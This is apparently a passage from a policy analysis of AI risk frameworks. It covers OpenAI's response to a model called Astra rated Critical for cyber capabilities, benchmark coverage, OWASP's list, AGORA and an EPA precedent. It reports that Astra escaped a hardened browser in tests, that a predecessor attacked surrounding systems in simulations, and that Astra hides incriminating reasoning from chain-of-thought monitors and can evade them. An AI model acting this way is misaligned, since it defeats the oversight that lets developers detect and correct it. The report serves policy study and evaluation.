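|---|---|
| Start on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Announced stricter controls within a day of the finding |
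| Add safeguards during development for a model at or near Critical | Isolated its test environments, restricted network access and monitored Astra's actions |
| At Critical, halt development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards and security standards | Paused work that did not meet the new requirements and continued some that did |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Promised an update in August, but still applied the 2025 version in September |
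| Release a model only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Judged them sufficient on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September |

The largest difference is between halting development and slowing it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. For a model at Critical, OpenAI had written the stricter instruction to "halt further development".

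OpenAI can defend the partial pause by pointing out that the halt applies to models that have reached the Critical level, and in early August it had only failed to rule that level out. It could also say that it had specified its security standards by then, since it paused only the work that fell short of them.

The first defence is weak, because OpenAI had written in May that it had treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were. The second is stronger but hard to check, because OpenAI never said how detailed the standards had to be, or whether anyone outside the company had to see them before work could resume. The published framework, still the 2025 version, contained no Critical standard.

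A company that wants outsiders to be able to verify a halt in training could publish in advance the conditions for ending it. For example, it could promise to restart only after an outside team has spent two weeks trying to break out of the test environment and failed. Outsiders could then compare the restart date with the test date.

### Separating the rating from the break-in

Hugging Face's systems had been breached only weeks before the Astra finding, so OpenAI had two reasons to tighten its security. OpenAI's statements indicate which event prompted some of the steps.

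| Step | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Immediate pause on research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | The break-in |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | Mainly the break-in |
| Largest planned training run on hold until 28 August | Unclear, probably both |
| Strictest security for all work with Astra | The Critical finding |
| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, not only in training and tests | The Critical finding |

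OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of the two-week pause. On 18 August it cited both the break-in and the evidence about Astra. On 1 September it said the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden its training systems. Crediting the whole pause to the framework would therefore overstate what the framework achieved.

The last step in the table is the best evidence that the rating itself changed what OpenAI did. OpenAI was already monitoring training and tests with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it extended that monitoring to all of Astra's tool use after the Critical finding. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

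OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, three weeks after the first finding and four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The longest delay therefore came from OpenAI's decision to act while it was still unsure, not from the final rating.

The wording of the threshold mattered too. In 2023, one way for a model to reach Critical was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025 OpenAI lowered the requirement to flaws in many well-protected critical systems. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Under the 2023 wording, those results might have supported only a High rating. Astra could still have reached Critical by the other route, planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from a general goal.

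The safeguards seem to have made Astra safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in some respects. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of Astra's work, but this monitoring, one of the main safeguards, became less reliable. The monitors partly depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to.

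The rating's effects also depend on the people who apply it. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI assigned a Preparedness team to run evaluations and forecast risks. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported the team's disbanding in July 2026, but that OpenAI says the team remains. If the report is right, OpenAI first applied its highest rating only weeks after disbanding the team it had created to prepare for it.

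Some of the changes look likely to last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework and introducing safeguards earlier in development. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described isolated test environments and close monitoring as part of its normal process from training onwards.

### Which risks the tests cover

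A risk can rank high in law while few public tests measure it. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues used language models to sort 194,955 questions from widely used AI benchmarks (standard test sets) by the model abilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's rules.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for models' tendency to make things up and 31.2% for unreliable performance, leaving about 7% for everything else. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, although these abilities are central to loss of control, one of the Code's four named risks.

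Most of these benchmarks were older than the Code, so their makers couldn't have followed its priorities. This makes the count a baseline for measuring the Code's effect. If a new count of benchmarks made after July 2025 found that 10% of questions concerned loss of control, that would suggest a change, but the cause could be either the Code or researchers' growing worry about AI agents.

Counting questions also understates some kinds of testing, because a question about a historical date takes a model a few seconds, while a hacking challenge can take hours. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with 11 challenges on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) and four on stealth. The model solved three of the first group and one of the second. These 15 challenges would make up less than 0.01% of the questions in the *Bench-2-CoP* collection if they were added to it,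 yet Google uses them to assess one of the most serious dangers on its list.

Even a good test may lead to different action after a company revises its list. An earlier Google model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the company's early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better on one set of biology questions and about the same on another, but it did not reach the warning level because Google had changed its method to focus more on real-world harm. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. The new method may well be more accurate, but the changed result doesn't mean that the newer model had less knowledge of weapons.

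### How security teams use OWASP's list

OWASP's influence is easiest to see in testing tools. Garak and a similar open-source program, promptfoo, link their tests to entries on OWASP's list. A team can use those links to choose its tests and report the results under headings its customers recognise.

The links show that toolmakers use OWASP's categories, but not that they follow its order. A program that runs ten groups of tests may give the tenth as much time as the first, in which case whether a risk is on the list matters far more than where it ranks.

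The same is true of contracts. Suppose a hospital requires its chatbot supplier to test for "the OWASP Top 10". The supplier must test for improper output handling, ranked tenth, just as it must test for prompt injection. The clause doesn't require it to test for the eleventh-ranked risk, even if that risk scored only slightly lower.

A contract also needs to name the edition, because supply chain problems ranked third in 2025 and excessive agency ranked third in 2026. If the hospital's contract requires only a test of "OWASP risk 3", a supplier could check where its components came from and never examine what the chatbot has permission to do.

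Excessive agency moved from sixth to third on OWASP's list in August 2026. To test whether rank matters, researchers could compare security teams' spending on limiting AI agents' permissions before and after the change, in companies that use the list and similar companies that don't. If spending rose by 30% in the first group and 25% in the second, most of the first group's increase would be due to something else, such as the spread of agents, and the list could account for about five percentage points.

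### Counting risks in laws and policies

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University keeps an archive of AI laws and policies called AGORA. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has worked with CSET to sort hundreds of AGORA documents by which of MIT's risk categories they cover, using language models. This sorting can help legislators find risks that few governments have addressed.

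The number of documents that cover a risk is a poor measure of how much anyone is doing about it. If 100 government strategies mention discrimination and one law lets a regulator stop the release of a dangerous model, the count is 100 to 1, though the one law may change more. The count can also include rules that don't apply yet. The EU's AI Act covers hiring software, but employers and their suppliers won't have to meet its high-risk requirements until December 2027.

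AGORA also includes company policies, including OpenAI's 2023 framework. Someone who searched the archive for persuasion could count that document as coverage, although OpenAI withdrew its commitment on persuasion in April 2025. A useful count would separate binding duties from promises, and rules in force from those delayed or replaced.

Researchers can look for borrowed wording to judge whether a list influenced a law. New York's use of California's damage threshold is strong evidence of this kind, because two legislatures would be unlikely to independently choose the same numbers and the same three routes to catastrophe. A mention of cyberattacks in both laws is much weaker evidence, because nearly everyone worries about them.

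### When the EPA ranked its own priorities

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) provides an unusually direct comparison between a ranking and the work that followed. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 of the agency's managers and specialists ranked 31 environmental problems separately by risk of cancer, other illness, ecological damage and harm to welfare (such as property damage). No problem ranked high on all four.

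The staff then compared the risks with the agency's effort on each. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, ranked high but received little effort, as did other indoor air pollution, global warming and the loss of the ozone layer. Hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks received much more effort but ranked medium or low. The staff concluded that the EPA's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the staff's own risk estimates.

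The agency may still have been spending its money well. The staff ranked the risk that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the controls were working. They also left out the cost of reducing each risk. Suppose another $10 million spent on waste sites would prevent 20 illnesses, while the same sum for indoor air would prevent five because inspectors have no power to enter private homes. The waste sites would then be the better use of the money, even if indoor air caused more illness in total.

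The law also limited the agency's choices. In 1986, the year before the report, Congress increased Superfund, the fund for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, to $8.5 billion. The EPA's staff couldn't move that money to other risks, even if they ranked the sites below radon.

The report changed how officials talked about priorities. The EPA's Science Advisory Board reviewed it and, in *Reducing Risk* (1990), urged the agency to focus its effort where it could reduce risk the most. States and cities produced their own comparative rankings. The effect on spending was harder to see, because hazardous waste remained one of the agency's largest programmes.

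Some of the neglected problems got more attention soon after the report, probably because lawmakers were responding to the same evidence as the EPA's staff rather than to the ranking. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer in September 1987, seven months after the report, but they had been negotiating over the ozone layer for years. Congress passed a law on indoor radon in 1988, but radon had been a public concern since 1984, when a worker at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant set off its radiation alarms because of the gas in his own house.

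### Whether catastrophic risks crowd out present harms

Some critics argue that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from harms already happening, such as discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then asked about their concerns.

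Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. The first result is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which people have a fixed amount of concern, so worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked a convenient result afterwards.

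The experiments measured how people responded to a few headlines. Years of news coverage could affect them differently, and so could the choices editors make when they have to drop one story to fit another.

Public opinion also can't show what happens to budgets, because people can become more worried about two dangers at once, while inspectors have a fixed number of hours to divide between them. Suppose a regulator has 100 staff working on discrimination and moves 20 of them to catastrophic risks. The staff working on discrimination falls by a fifth, even if every voter is as worried about it as before. If the legislature instead funds 20 new staff for catastrophic risks, all 100 can keep working on discrimination.

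The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. In 2025, the company narrowed its framework to the most severe harms and removed persuasion from the process that could stop a release. This is the kind of displacement the critics describe, although OpenAI kept other safeguards against persuasion. When the company strengthened its controls on Astra in 2026, it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not report cuts to its work on everyday harms. Astra also did better than its predecessor in all six areas where OpenAI tests protections for teenagers, such as self-harm and eating disorders.

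Better scores don't show how OpenAI divided its staff, since a more capable model might improve in many areas without much extra work. The most useful evidence would be annual figures for the money and staff a company or regulator assigns to each type of risk. Researchers could then check whether spending on present harms fell when a catastrophic risk moved up the list, and whether it fell further than at similar organisations that had kept their old priorities.
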